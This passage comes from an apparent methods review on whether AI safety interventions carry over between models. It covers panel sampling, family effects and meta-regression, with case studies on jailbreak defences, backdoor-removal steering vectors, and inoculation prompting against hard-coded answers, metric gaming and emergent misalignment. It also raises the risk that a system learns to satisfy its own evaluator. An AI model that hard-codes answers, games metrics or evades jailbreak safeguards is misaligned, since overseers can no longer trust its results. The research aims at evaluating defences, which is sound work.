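Researchers can place candidate models on these dimensions with short tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-question test for each dimension, and on models that they had not used to choose the questions, the short tests ranked models much as the full benchmarks did (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). The main experiment should use different requests from those in the placement tests. Otherwise, a model that looked permissive by chance will appear to improve when it is retested.

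The three dimensions describe how models behave without an added intervention. They are reasonable guesses about where an intervention's effects might differ, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the dimensions' labels summarize the data and are not validated concepts.

### Varied panels and random samples

Testing a deliberately varied panel can expose failures that testing a dozen similar models would miss, but the panel contains a larger share of unusual models than the population does. It therefore cannot show how common failures are in the population. The estimated average effect may also be biased, and the estimate of τ will often be too large.

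A random sample, by contrast, supports claims about how common failures are on the list it was drawn from, but it may miss some small developers completely. If researchers draw twelve models at random from the list of 192, which contains 36 Qwen models, the sample will include about two Qwen models on average. Related models don't reduce the effective sample size for this purpose, because they appear in proportion to their numbers on the list. The design effect applies when researchers pick a few families and take several models from each, or when they want to draw conclusions about families that aren't on the list.

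Sampling at random from a list also gives each model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. A regulator concerned with total harm might prefer to make widely used models more likely to be selected.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by dividing the list into groups, for example by developer and model size, and drawing models at random from each group. Every group then appears in the panel, and weighting each group's results by its share of the list gives an estimate for the whole list.

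### Analysing results by family

When a panel contains relatives, the random-effects model needs a separate term for families:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + f_j + u_{ij} + e_{ij} \qquad\qquad f_j \sim N(0,\tau_f^2) \qquad u_{ij} \sim N(0,\tau_m^2)$$

Here $f_j$ is the amount by which the effect in family *j* differs from the population average, $u_{ij}$ is the further deviation of model *i* within that family, and $e_{ij}$ is measurement noise. The correlation within families is then

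$$\rho = \frac{\tau_f^2}{\tau_f^2+\tau_m^2}$$

Studies of model capabilities already include terms for model family in their statistical analyses. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which tests mathematical reasoning in several languages, uses a family term so that families with many versions do not count as many independent observations. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), in its analysis of model size, allows both average accuracy and the rate of improvement with size to differ by family, and warns that omitting these terms makes confidence intervals too narrow.

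Researchers who analyse individual answers in a study of a safety intervention also need a random slope for each model family, not just a separate average.

Linguists face the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem, when they compare languages. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, examines a claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The correlation is 0.39 across 1,182 languages, but 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. So the pattern comes from differences between families and disappears among related languages. Similarly, an intervention could seem to work better in larger models only because one developer makes large models that happen to respond well.

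Family terms are a crude correction because they treat all members of a family as equally close. Jäger gives the example of Spanish, which they treat as equally close to Portuguese and Greek because all three are Indo-European. Similarly, two versions of a model released a month apart are closer than two models that share only a developer. Linguists can use a family tree instead of simple groups. A distance measure like Ritch's could be used to build one for models with public weights, though a tree based on weights may not reflect how similarly the models respond.

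No method can estimate ρ well from only a few families. Suppose researchers measure the effects without error in three families of four models each and estimate a ρ of 0.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.99, so the twelve models could be equivalent to anywhere from three to eight independent ones. A simpler alternative is to average the effects within each family and treat the three averages as the data. The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 4.3 instead of 1.96, so three families can establish little about other families.

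### Leaving out models and families

Another common check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out a different model each time. In the five-model example, the average fall in harmful answers is between 8.75 and 11.5 points whichever model is left out, so no single model produces the result. This does not show that the prompt works in every model, because each analysis averages over four models. The prompt's effect in model D, for example, could still be zero.

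Leaving out one model at a time is also a weak test if other models from the same family stay in. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) used two GLM models and two DeepSeek models to study whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Its main result stayed significant whichever model was left out, but it never left out a whole family. Without GLM-5.3, the evidence weakened from 5.2 standard errors to 2.2, though much of that drop could come from having less data, since GLM-5.3 supplied 1,000 of the 1,600 observations. Researchers should compare the size of the effect with and without each model, not just its significance.

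*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) illustrates the limits of testing a narrow range of models. Yang and Song studied why models direct so much attention to the first token of a text, and could use a model's internal state to predict when this would start. They checked the prediction by leaving out one model at a time, but the four models with usable data came from only two developers. In a separate experiment, altering the internal state weakened the later attention pattern in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, from those two developers, but strengthened it in GPT-OSS, from a third.

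Leaving out whole families is a stricter test. Suppose A, B and C in the five-model example belong to one family and D and E to another. Without the first family, the average fall is 7 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 12.5. There is still a benefit, but it could be much smaller than the overall average of 10 points.

The same check can show that a result depends on which families are in the panel. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) compared how five families responded to small changes in training, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same pattern of responses and 0 means no relation. For mathematics, the average similarity stayed between 0.63 and 0.78 whichever family was left out. For science, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.49, so a study with one family fewer could have found moderate agreement or none. The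 paper describes its results as specific to these five families.

Researchers can also fit a prediction to all but one family and test it on the family left out. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, did this with three families that supplied 381, 171 and 108 cases. It weighted the families equally in the average so that the largest would not dominate. This provides only three tests of whether the prediction carries over to a new family, however many cases each family supplies. If all three families share a quirk that other models lack, leaving out one at a time cannot reveal it.

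### How researchers choose models

Researchers often choose which models to test partly for convenience. Hirsch and colleagues chose five models for availability, speed and technical diversity, and needed ones that could run on local machines to keep data private. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models available through one commercial service. Open-weight models are especially attractive because they are cheap, their versions don't change and researchers can examine their internals. Steering vectors usually require access to a model's internals, so studies of them rarely include the leading commercial systems.

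Testing only convenient models is a problem when their convenience is related to the size of the effect. Small open models may follow a safety prompt less reliably than large commercial ones, or may have more harmful behaviour for it to remove. Hirsch and colleagues found that four commercial models initially outperformed the best local model on the same task by 3 to 9 percentage points on a combined measure of accuracy. Adding even two or three models of the missing kind can show whether such a gap also affects how well an intervention works.

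Models can also drop out during a study. Of the 192 models in the safety analysis, 23 lacked results for at least one benchmark and another 35 lacked some of the judges' scores, which left 134 for finding the three dimensions. Three of the six Anthropic models were among the 23. Such losses can unbalance a panel that was balanced at the start, so researchers should report which models they lost and why.

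Choosing models after seeing the results is much worse. Suppose an intervention has no effect on average, τ is 5 points and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. Researchers test ten models and report the five with the best results. The average benefit in those five will be about 4.7 points, which would be statistically significant by the usual calculation. Discarding the worst results also removes much of the variation, so the five estimates will differ only about as much as noise alone would produce, and Q and I² would not reveal the problem.

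This can happen without any intent to deceive. Researchers may drop a model because it "did not follow the prompt properly", even though the experiment should count that failure. They may also keep adding models until the average is significant.

Choosing models by their results is legitimate for some purposes. Hirsch and colleagues wanted a good classifier, so they tried every set of three from their five models and kept the set whose combined vote performed best. They cross-validated the choice, selecting models on some packages and scoring them on others. This guards against choosing a set that does well only on particular packages, but it would not make the three chosen models representative of other models.

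Preregistration, publishing a dated plan before collecting the data, prevents most of these problems. For a study of several models, the plan should name each model and version, or give the rule for choosing them. It should also define the families, their weights, and what will happen if a provider withdraws a model or too many answers are unusable. Researchers can still add analyses later if they label them as additions, as *Richness Is Not Evenness* does with its family comparison. But preregistering a convenient panel, such as five small open models, does not make it representative.

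## What happened when interventions were tested on more models

When researchers have tested interventions on more models, the results have ranged from almost no benefit outside the original models to a benefit in all 14 models tested. The cases below are not a random sample, because researchers tend to retest methods that are popular or that they already doubt, and striking results are easier to publish. Counting the failures here would therefore not show how often interventions fail on new models in general.

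The prediction intervals below are rough because few of these papers publish a standard error for each model's effect. The intervals use the standard formula with the standard deviation of the estimates in place of τ, which counts noise as real variation between models. They also treat the models as independent.

### DoLa beyond Llama 1

DoLa aims to make a language model's answers more factual by changing how it chooses each word. The model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can extract a provisional prediction of the next word after each one. DoLa compares the final prediction with an earlier one and favours the words whose probability rose most between the two. Its developers reported results only for Llama 1, a family of models from Meta.

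In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR, where the task is to find the correct continuation of a news text. The table shows scores out of 100. The second TruthfulQA score is the share of probability that the model gives to the correct answers, of which there can be several.

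| Model | TruthfulQA, one correct answer | Change | TruthfulQA, several correct answers: change | FACTOR: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | +6 | +11 | +5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | +3 | +15 | −3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
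| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | −2 | −7 | −1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | −5 | −17 | 0 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia gained much on TruthfulQA, and Pythia got worse on FACTOR. The average change in the first column is −0.1 points with a standard deviation of 3, which gives a prediction interval of about −7 to 7 for another model. The intervals for the other two columns are about −21 to 21 and −5 to 5. All three are almost centred on zero, so these results give no reason to expect DoLa to help an eleventh model.

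Da Silva and colleagues tuned DoLa separately for each model. They tried four ranges of layers from which DoLa could take the earlier prediction, then six values of a cut-off that excludes unlikely words. They reported the setting that scored best on the test itself, which favours DoLa. Because they tuned it for each model, they tested the recipe rather than an artefact with unsuitable settings carried over from Llama 1.

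Part of the original gain came from a scoring error by DoLa's developers, who left out a step that converts the method's output into probabilities. With that step restored, Llama 1's gain on the second TruthfulQA measure fell from 23 points to 11, while its gain on the first stayed at 6. Recalculating the original result revealed this error, which testing more models would not have done.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers of several models and found that both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore does little to help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

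The researchers could not explain why models differ. They suspected the second stage of pretraining in newer models, but OLMo, the only model whose intermediate versions they could examine, showed the late jump long before that stage began. Design differences, such as number of layers or vocabulary size, did not explain the results either. DoLa did little or nothing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the evidence supports only a claim about Llama 1.

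### Function vectors and task vectors

The same paper tested two steering methods, function vectors and task vectors, on many more models. Both compress a few worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a list of numbers. Researchers add a function vector to the model's activations at one layer, or replace the activations with a task vector. If the method works, the model can do the task without seeing the examples.

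The original studies had used only a few models. Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as finding antonyms and translating words. They compared the model's accuracy with each vector to its accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the accuracy achieved with examples.

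| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Whether function vectors generalize depends heavily on whether tuning counts as part of the intervention. For the tuned version, the researchers tried eight strengths and eight vector sizes at every layer and kept the best score for each combination of model and task. Even so, the tuned vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks, so a setting found on one model may be a poor choice for another.

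Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Post-training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors less effective. These tasks do not measure safety, but many safety interventions also edit activations at a single layer. The results suggest that such vectors can work in many models after tuning, but that they should be tested on each new model.

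### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaw. During training, researchers add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. The model tends to learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction rather than as a general habit.

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on narrow data, such as insecure code, that normally makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour for all three datasets. They repeated the result on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

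Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. It reduced hard-coded answers to programming problems, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong maths answers, and toxic replies. But they mostly used a different model for each task, so a difference between two results could come from the model or the task.

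Inoculation also had a side effect in two of the six models tested, making them more likely to misbehave when someone asked them to. After training on hard-coded answers with inoculation, Qwen 2.5 produced more of them on request than a version trained without it, and it also followed more harmful instructions on a separate test. Qwen 2, an earlier generation of the same family, and Mixtral were trained on the same kind of data, but they did not hard-code more on request and followed slightly fewer harmful instructions.

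*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested the method on three newer models. The table shows how strongly each model displayed the unwanted behaviour, on a scale of 0 to 100, after training without and with inoculation. The first row gives results for the plain method, and the others for a version that mixes in clean examples.

| Unwanted behaviour | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
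|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless sports advice | 88.7 → 28.5 | 76.9 → 19.4 | 42.5 → 42.4 |
| Gaming a metric | 78.4 → 16.9 | 80.7 → 17.7 | 44.2 → 31.3 |
| Hard-coding answers | 96.3 → 4.9 | 98.5 → 5.3 | 87.1 → 5.7 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 29.8 → 17.7 | Not tested | 14.9 → 14.7 |
| Harassment | 24.7 → 18.2 | 22.8 → 19.5 | 8.8 → 20.3 |

Inoculation almost eliminated OLMo's hard-coding, but it had no effect on the model's sports advice and was associated with more than twice as much harassment. The effect depends on the combination of model and behaviour, and testing several models on only one behaviour would miss this.

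For sports advice, the falls of 60, 58 and 0 points have a standard deviation of 34, and with only three models the prediction interval is far wider than the scale. The hard-coding results are more informative. In percentage points, their prediction interval runs from −5 to 182, which includes zero and impossible values, but the relative falls are 95%, 95% and 93%. Applying the same formula to the logarithms of the ratios predicts a fall of roughly 61% to 99% in another model. This is fair evidence that inoculation would greatly reduce hard-coding in a fourth model of this kind.

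The benefit also depends on how people later use the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers again under some system prompts, including harmless ones. In Africa and Holmes's main tests, models gave misaligned answers to 12% to 32% of questions when the prompt included the training instruction, excluding cases where the comparison was uninformative. The best-supported claim is therefore that inoculation often reduces unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts, not that it removes the behaviour.

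Some of the variation may come from how strongly the instruction draws out the bad behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of it usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to draw out harmful behaviour at all, possibly because the models refused. But this can't be the whole explanation, because inoculation still worked on Qwen 2 even though no instruction made it hard-code answers before training.

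### An instruction that helped in English and backfired in Japanese

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents living in a facility under an increasingly coercive authority. Fukui instructed some or all of the agents to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people, then scored each conversation on an index based on keywords and formatting. The index rose with private monologue and sexual content and fell with protective statements.

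In the first study, of 150 simulations, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (95% interval 0.06 to 1.92). One explanation is that protective statements in Japanese were mostly general appeals to group harmony, which did not challenge the person causing harm.

Fukui then ran 80 simulations to compare three models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. The improvement in English held across the models, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. The evidence for the Japanese conclusion is weaker. Each combination of model, language and condition probably had no more than about ten simulations. With ten per condition, a test would detect an effect as large as the original English one about 97% of the time, but one as large as the original Japanese one only about 37%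 of the time.

Even if both effects were present in every model, researchers would therefore often find the English effect in all of them but miss the Japanese one in some. The results support a benefit in English in the three models tested, and they show that the instruction is not safe in every language. They are much weaker evidence that the other models don't have the Japanese problem.

### Four defences on two models

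In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) measured the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on seven models. They tested four defences on two of the models, using 20 attacks for each. Without a defence, 50% of the attacks succeeded on Mistral-7B and 45% on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Success rate, Mistral-7B | Success rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
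|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Block suspicious keywords | 35% | 25% |
| Remind the model to refuse harmful requests | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrase the request first | 60% | 5% |
| Block unusual-looking text | 50% | 45% |

Paraphrasing cut the attack success rate by 40 percentage points on Llama, but the rate rose by 10 points on Mistral. That rise is only two extra successful attacks out of 20, as Niloy and Rahaman point out, so it does not show that paraphrasing harms Mistral. There is better evidence that paraphrasing affects the two models differently. The effects differ by 50 points, with a standard error of about 20 if the estimates are independent (p = 0.01), though this is the most extreme of four comparisons.

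Faulty scoring may have caused much of that difference. Niloy and Rahaman scored the defences with a simple program that looked for standard refusal phrases, but it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B produced many of these. Over a larger set of 250 attacks, the program counted 40.8% as successful on Llama, while an AI judge counted 18.4%. On Mistral the error went the other way, and the program counted 39.6% while the AI judge counted 62.0%.

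If many of Llama's supposed failures were refusals, paraphrasing may have changed how Llama worded its refusals more than how often it refused. The same flaw affects the more encouraging finding that the reminder cut successful attacks by 40 points on both models. Niloy and Rahaman call all the defence results provisional. They also had each model paraphrase its own requests, so a difference in the models' skill at paraphrasing could be mistaken for a difference in how they respond to the defence.

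### MENTOR on 14 models

*MENTOR* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most consistent benefits across a large panel of models. MENTOR is a system built around a model to catch risks that a request only implies, such as a student's question that hints at self-harm. It finds relevant safety rules and gives them to the model with the request. A second model, the evaluator, then scores the answer, and if the score is too low, the original model revises its answer up to twice.

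Shan and colleagues tested MENTOR on 14 models from ten developers, using 1,500 questions about education, finance and management that they had not used to develop it. The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 57.8% to 11.6% with the rules alone and to 4.4% with revisions. The rate fell in all 14 models, whose starting rates ranged from 20.8% to 88.5%. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Unsafe answers before | After | Fall (points) | Relative fall |
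|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 18.9% | 70 | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 87.4% | 5.9% | 82 | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 3.8% | 80 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.2% | 8.8% | 66 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 13.1% | 53 | 80% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 62.8% | 1.1% | 62 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.8% | Almost 0% | 21 | Almost 100% |

The falls across all 14 models have a standard deviation of about 18 points, mostly because the starting rates differ so much. The prediction interval for the fall in another model is roughly 12 to 95 points. If the 14 were a random sample, 14 successes would also give an upper bound of about 19% on the share of models where the intervention fails. That bound is too optimistic because some of the models share a developer, with three from OpenAI, two from Meta and two from Alibaba.

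The way safety was measured is a greater concern than the number of models tested. The same evaluator decides whether an answer needs revision and later counts the unsafe answers, so MENTOR could succeed by learning to satisfy that evaluator. Shan and colleagues checked this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B with two other AI judges that had no part in the revisions. Using a general safety standard, both judges found that the average rate of unsafe answers fell from about 70% to about 4%. People who compared 900 pairs of answers from the same three models preferred MENTOR's answer in 86% of cases and the original in 2%.

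These checks make it very credible that MENTOR helped the three larger models a lot. They don't cover the small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which still gave the most unsafe answers after MENTOR. In a comparison on the same three larger models, with at most one revision, average helpfulness fell from 4.81 to 4.61 on a five-point scale.

MENTOR's design probably helps it work across models. It checks each answer and asks for another attempt if the answer fails, so it can compensate for a model that responds poorly to the rules. DoLa has no such check and depends on a particular pattern inside the model. A self-reminder, which is a simpler prompt, also did well in Shan and colleagues' comparison, cutting the average rate of unsafe answers in the three models from 63.2% to 14.7%. This kind of defence worked best in Niloy and Rahaman's tests.

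### Safety directions carried from one model to another

All the cases so far apply the same method or instruction to each model. Some researchers have instead tried to transfer a steering vector from one model to another. The numbers in two models' activations do not correspond, so the researchers first run the same texts through both models and learn a mapping, a formula that converts one model's activations into the other's. They then use it to convert the vector.

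In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (ICML 2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues transferred vectors for refusing harmful requests and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that cause bad behaviour) from one model to another. The transfers changed behaviour as expected in experiments across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the researchers could also use small models to steer larger ones.

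Pushing a model's activations in almost any direction may disrupt its behaviour, so a change in behaviour does not prove that the vector carried the intended meaning. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) tested for this. Syed trained four small models on insecure code, which made them insert code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed then calculated the average difference between activations before and after this training and subtracted it while the model ran.

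| Model | Answers containing code, out of 115 | After subtracting the model's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 |

The recipe worked in all four models, with an average fall of 32 percentage points. Because so few models were tested, the prediction interval for the fall is wide, from about −19 to 84 points. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, so the direction of the vector clearly mattered in those models. The evidence that it mattered in Gemma was borderline.

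Syed also tried all 12 ways of mapping a vector from one of these models to another. Six of them reduced the number of answers containing code, by 13 to 46 out of 115, but none of the mappings to Gemma worked. Even in the six successful cases, random vectors or vectors at right angles to the mapped one had comparable effects. Without that comparison, six successes in 12 would have looked like moderately good evidence of transfer. The experiment supports calculating a new vector for each model, but it does not show that one model's vector carries a specific correction to another.

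Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, tried transferring an intervention between less similar models, from language models to image generators. They calculated a safety vector from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in a language model. Using only harmless text, they learned a mapping to convert the vector for the text encoder, the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. They then added the converted vector to the encoder. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images in tests that used a vector from Llama-3.1-8B and a linear mapping.

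| Image generator | No vector | Random vector | Vector from Llama | Generator's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The transferred vector worked almost as well as one calculated in the generator itself. It reduced unsafe images by 16 to 21 points, with a prediction interval of about 9 to 30 points for another generator. But a random vector also reduced them by 16 points in Qwen-Image and 13 in Z-Image-Turbo. The transferred vector's advantage over the random one was about 17 points in each Flux model and only 5 to 7 in the other two. The prediction interval for that advantage is −20 to 44 points, so the evidence that the transferred vector would reduce unsafe images more than a random vector in a new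 generator is much weaker than the evidence that it would reduce them at all.

In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, however, the random vector damaged the images more than the transferred one did. In Qwen-Image, the random vector lowered a score for how well images matched their captions from 0.332 to 0.279, while the transferred vector lowered it only to 0.319. This suggests the random vector removed unsafe content from these two generators partly by making them follow their prompts less closely, and the transferred vector was more selective. In the Flux models, the random vector did slightly less damage than the transferred one but barely changed the rate of unsafe images.

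The four generators are also less varied than they seem. Both Flux models received the vector through the same type of text encoder, while Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo use encoders from the Qwen family. Random vectors had almost no effect on the Flux pair but a large effect on the pair with Qwen encoders, so the four models may provide little more evidence of generalization than two independent models would. Poppi and colleagues also found reductions in a video generator, Wan2.2. The drop they highlight, from about 75% to 7%, overstates the improvement over the ordinary model because it starts from a version deliberately steered towards unsafe content.

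## Extending a result to a model unlike those tested

A prediction interval describes the effect in another model like those in the panel, but it does not cover one that is much larger, much newer or trained differently. Suppose models A to E are ordinary chat models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and a company wants to use the safety prompt in a reasoning model with 512 billion. The interval relies on exchangeability, meaning that nobody had a reason to expect a different effect in the new model. Here, the differences in size and training are obvious reasons to expect one.

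The true effect in the new model has three parts:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \mu + u_{\text{new}} + \text{shift}$$

As before, μ is the average effect in models like those tested, and *u* is the new model's deviation. The shift is the average effect in models like the new one minus μ. The prediction interval allows for μ and *u*, but the panel contains no information about the shift. Testing fifty more small chat models would narrow the interval without making it any more accurate for the large one.

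Even a modest shift makes the prediction interval much less reliable. If researchers knew that μ was 10 points and τ was 3, the 95% prediction interval would be 4.1 to 15.9. If the prompt were on average 8 points less effective in large reasoning models, that interval would contain the new model's true effect only about 24% of the time.

### Trends across model properties

If the effect changes steadily with some property of the models, researchers can try to estimate the shift. They regress the per-model effects on the property, which statisticians call meta-regression:

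$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + e_i$$

A property that changes the size of the effect is a moderator, and β₁ measures how strongly it does so. In the five-model example, suppose the models have these sizes:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Fall in harmful answers (points) | Fall on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 7.5 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 16 | 12 | 12.5 |
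| C | 32 | 15 | 15 |

The fitted line rises by 2.5 points each time the size doubles. With standard errors of 4 points, the 95% confidence interval for that slope is about 0.0 to 5.0 (p = 0.048), assuming that the models do not differ for any other reason. Size accounts for 95% of the variation between the estimates, but I² is only 3%, so nearly all of that variation could be noise, which size can't explain. The estimates also fit the line more closely than they should, since noise should typically leave them about 3 points from it and none is more than 1.5 points away.

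Extending the line beyond the tested sizes makes matters worse.

| Parameters (billions) | Predicted average fall (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 6.5 to 13.5 |
| 64 | 17.5 | 9.3 to 25.7 |
| 512 | 25 | 9.7 to 40.3 |
| 2,048 | 30 | 9.9 to 50.1 |

If all the models answer harmfully 30% of the time without the prompt, the last row predicts that the prompt would eliminate harmful answers, and the upper limits in the last two rows are impossible. The intervals also assume that the line stays straight. A curve that rises quickly and levels off at 14 points would come within 2 points of all five estimates, but it would predict a fall of 14 points rather than 25 at 512 billion parameters. The five models provide almost no evidence about whether the line or the curve is right.

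With few models, each property added to the regression makes a good fit by chance more likely. If *p* properties have nothing to do with the effect, a regression on *k* models will still appear to explain *p*/(*k* − 1) of the variation on average. With ten models and four irrelevant properties that is 44%, and with nine properties the regression fits perfectly whatever the data. Testing properties one at a time doesn't solve the problem, since with eight unrelated properties there is a 34% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Medical reviewers commonly want at least ten studies for each property tested. By that standard, ten models are enough to test one property, which the researchers should choose before seeing the results.

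### Shared mechanisms

An intervention might also carry over because the new model works the same way internally. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, which are respects in which two models could share a mechanism. Trott does not discuss safety interventions, but for each axis, the last column gives an example of one that would depend on it.

| Axis | What the two models share | Intervention that would depend on it |
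|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job, wherever they are | Finding a new steering vector in each model |
| Positional | Components at the same layer or relative depth | Reusing the layer setting from another model |
| Developmental | Components that form at the same point in training | Adding safety data at a fixed stage of training |
| Relational | Components that connect to others in the same way | Disabling one link in a chain of components |
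| Configurational | The same geometry of weights or activations | Copying a vector from one model to another |

Trott tested the positional and developmental axes on Pythia, a family of small open models. Its developers trained each size from nine random starting points. Trott used four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ran them on ten English stories at 16 stages of training. He looked for attention heads that direct most of their attention to the immediately preceding token.

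These heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The training curves of two models had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 otherwise, though any two curves that start low and end high will be strongly correlated. The heads' positions were much less consistent. Even among the smallest models, the heads formed in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others.

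The heads formed earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak in larger models. Trott analyzed 36 trained models, but they came in only four sizes and were all trained on the same data. The largest is less than a hundredth of the size of many current models.

For an intervention built on these heads, Trott's results would support searching for the right head in each new Pythia model, but not reusing the location found in another model. They would not show that the intervention has the same effect in each model, because Trott measured where the heads direct attention, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

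Evidence from changing a component is stronger, but it also has limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If replacing some of a model's activations changes how often it refuses, researchers can conclude that the replacement affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, because other pathways may produce the same behaviour. A second model could therefore have the same refusal mechanism and still respond weakly to the intervention if it also refuses in another way. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on models' internals and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed.

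Finding that a new model lacks the mechanism an intervention relies on can be more informative than finding that it has it. For example, the factuality method DoLa relies on correct answers gaining probability gradually from layer to layer. A researcher can check a new model for that pattern without running DoLa, and if the pattern is missing, there is little reason to expect DoLa to help. This reasoning doesn't apply to prompts, which may well work in models with very different internals.

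### Which differences to measure

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can transfer a causal effect from one population to another. They call this transportability. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can take the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

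$$E^* = \sum_z E(z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here *E*(*z*) is the effect at age *z* in the trial, *P*\*(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers of that age, and *E*\* is the effect predicted for New York without needing a trial there.

The same calculation can work for AI models if researchers know what makes them respond differently. Suppose the safety prompt tells a model to decline harmful requests and helps only when the model recognizes them as harmful. Model A recognizes 60% of harmful requests. The prompt lowers harmful answers by 20 points on those requests and has no effect on the rest, which gives the overall fall of 12 points. If a new model recognizes 90%, the predicted fall is 0.9 × 20, or 18 points. The researchers would need to measure recognition in the new model but not test the prompt on it.

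That prediction depends on the strong assumption that the prompt has the same effect on recognized requests in both models. Pearl and Bareinboim draw such assumptions as diagrams, marking every variable whose causes might differ between the two populations. An unmarked variable is assumed to work the same way in both. If every variable is marked, the populations have nothing in common that would let an experimental result carry over. For two AI models, the answer is the obvious variable to mark, since each model turns requests into answers in its own way. Leaving it unmarked requires evidence, such as similar effects on recognized requests in several different models.

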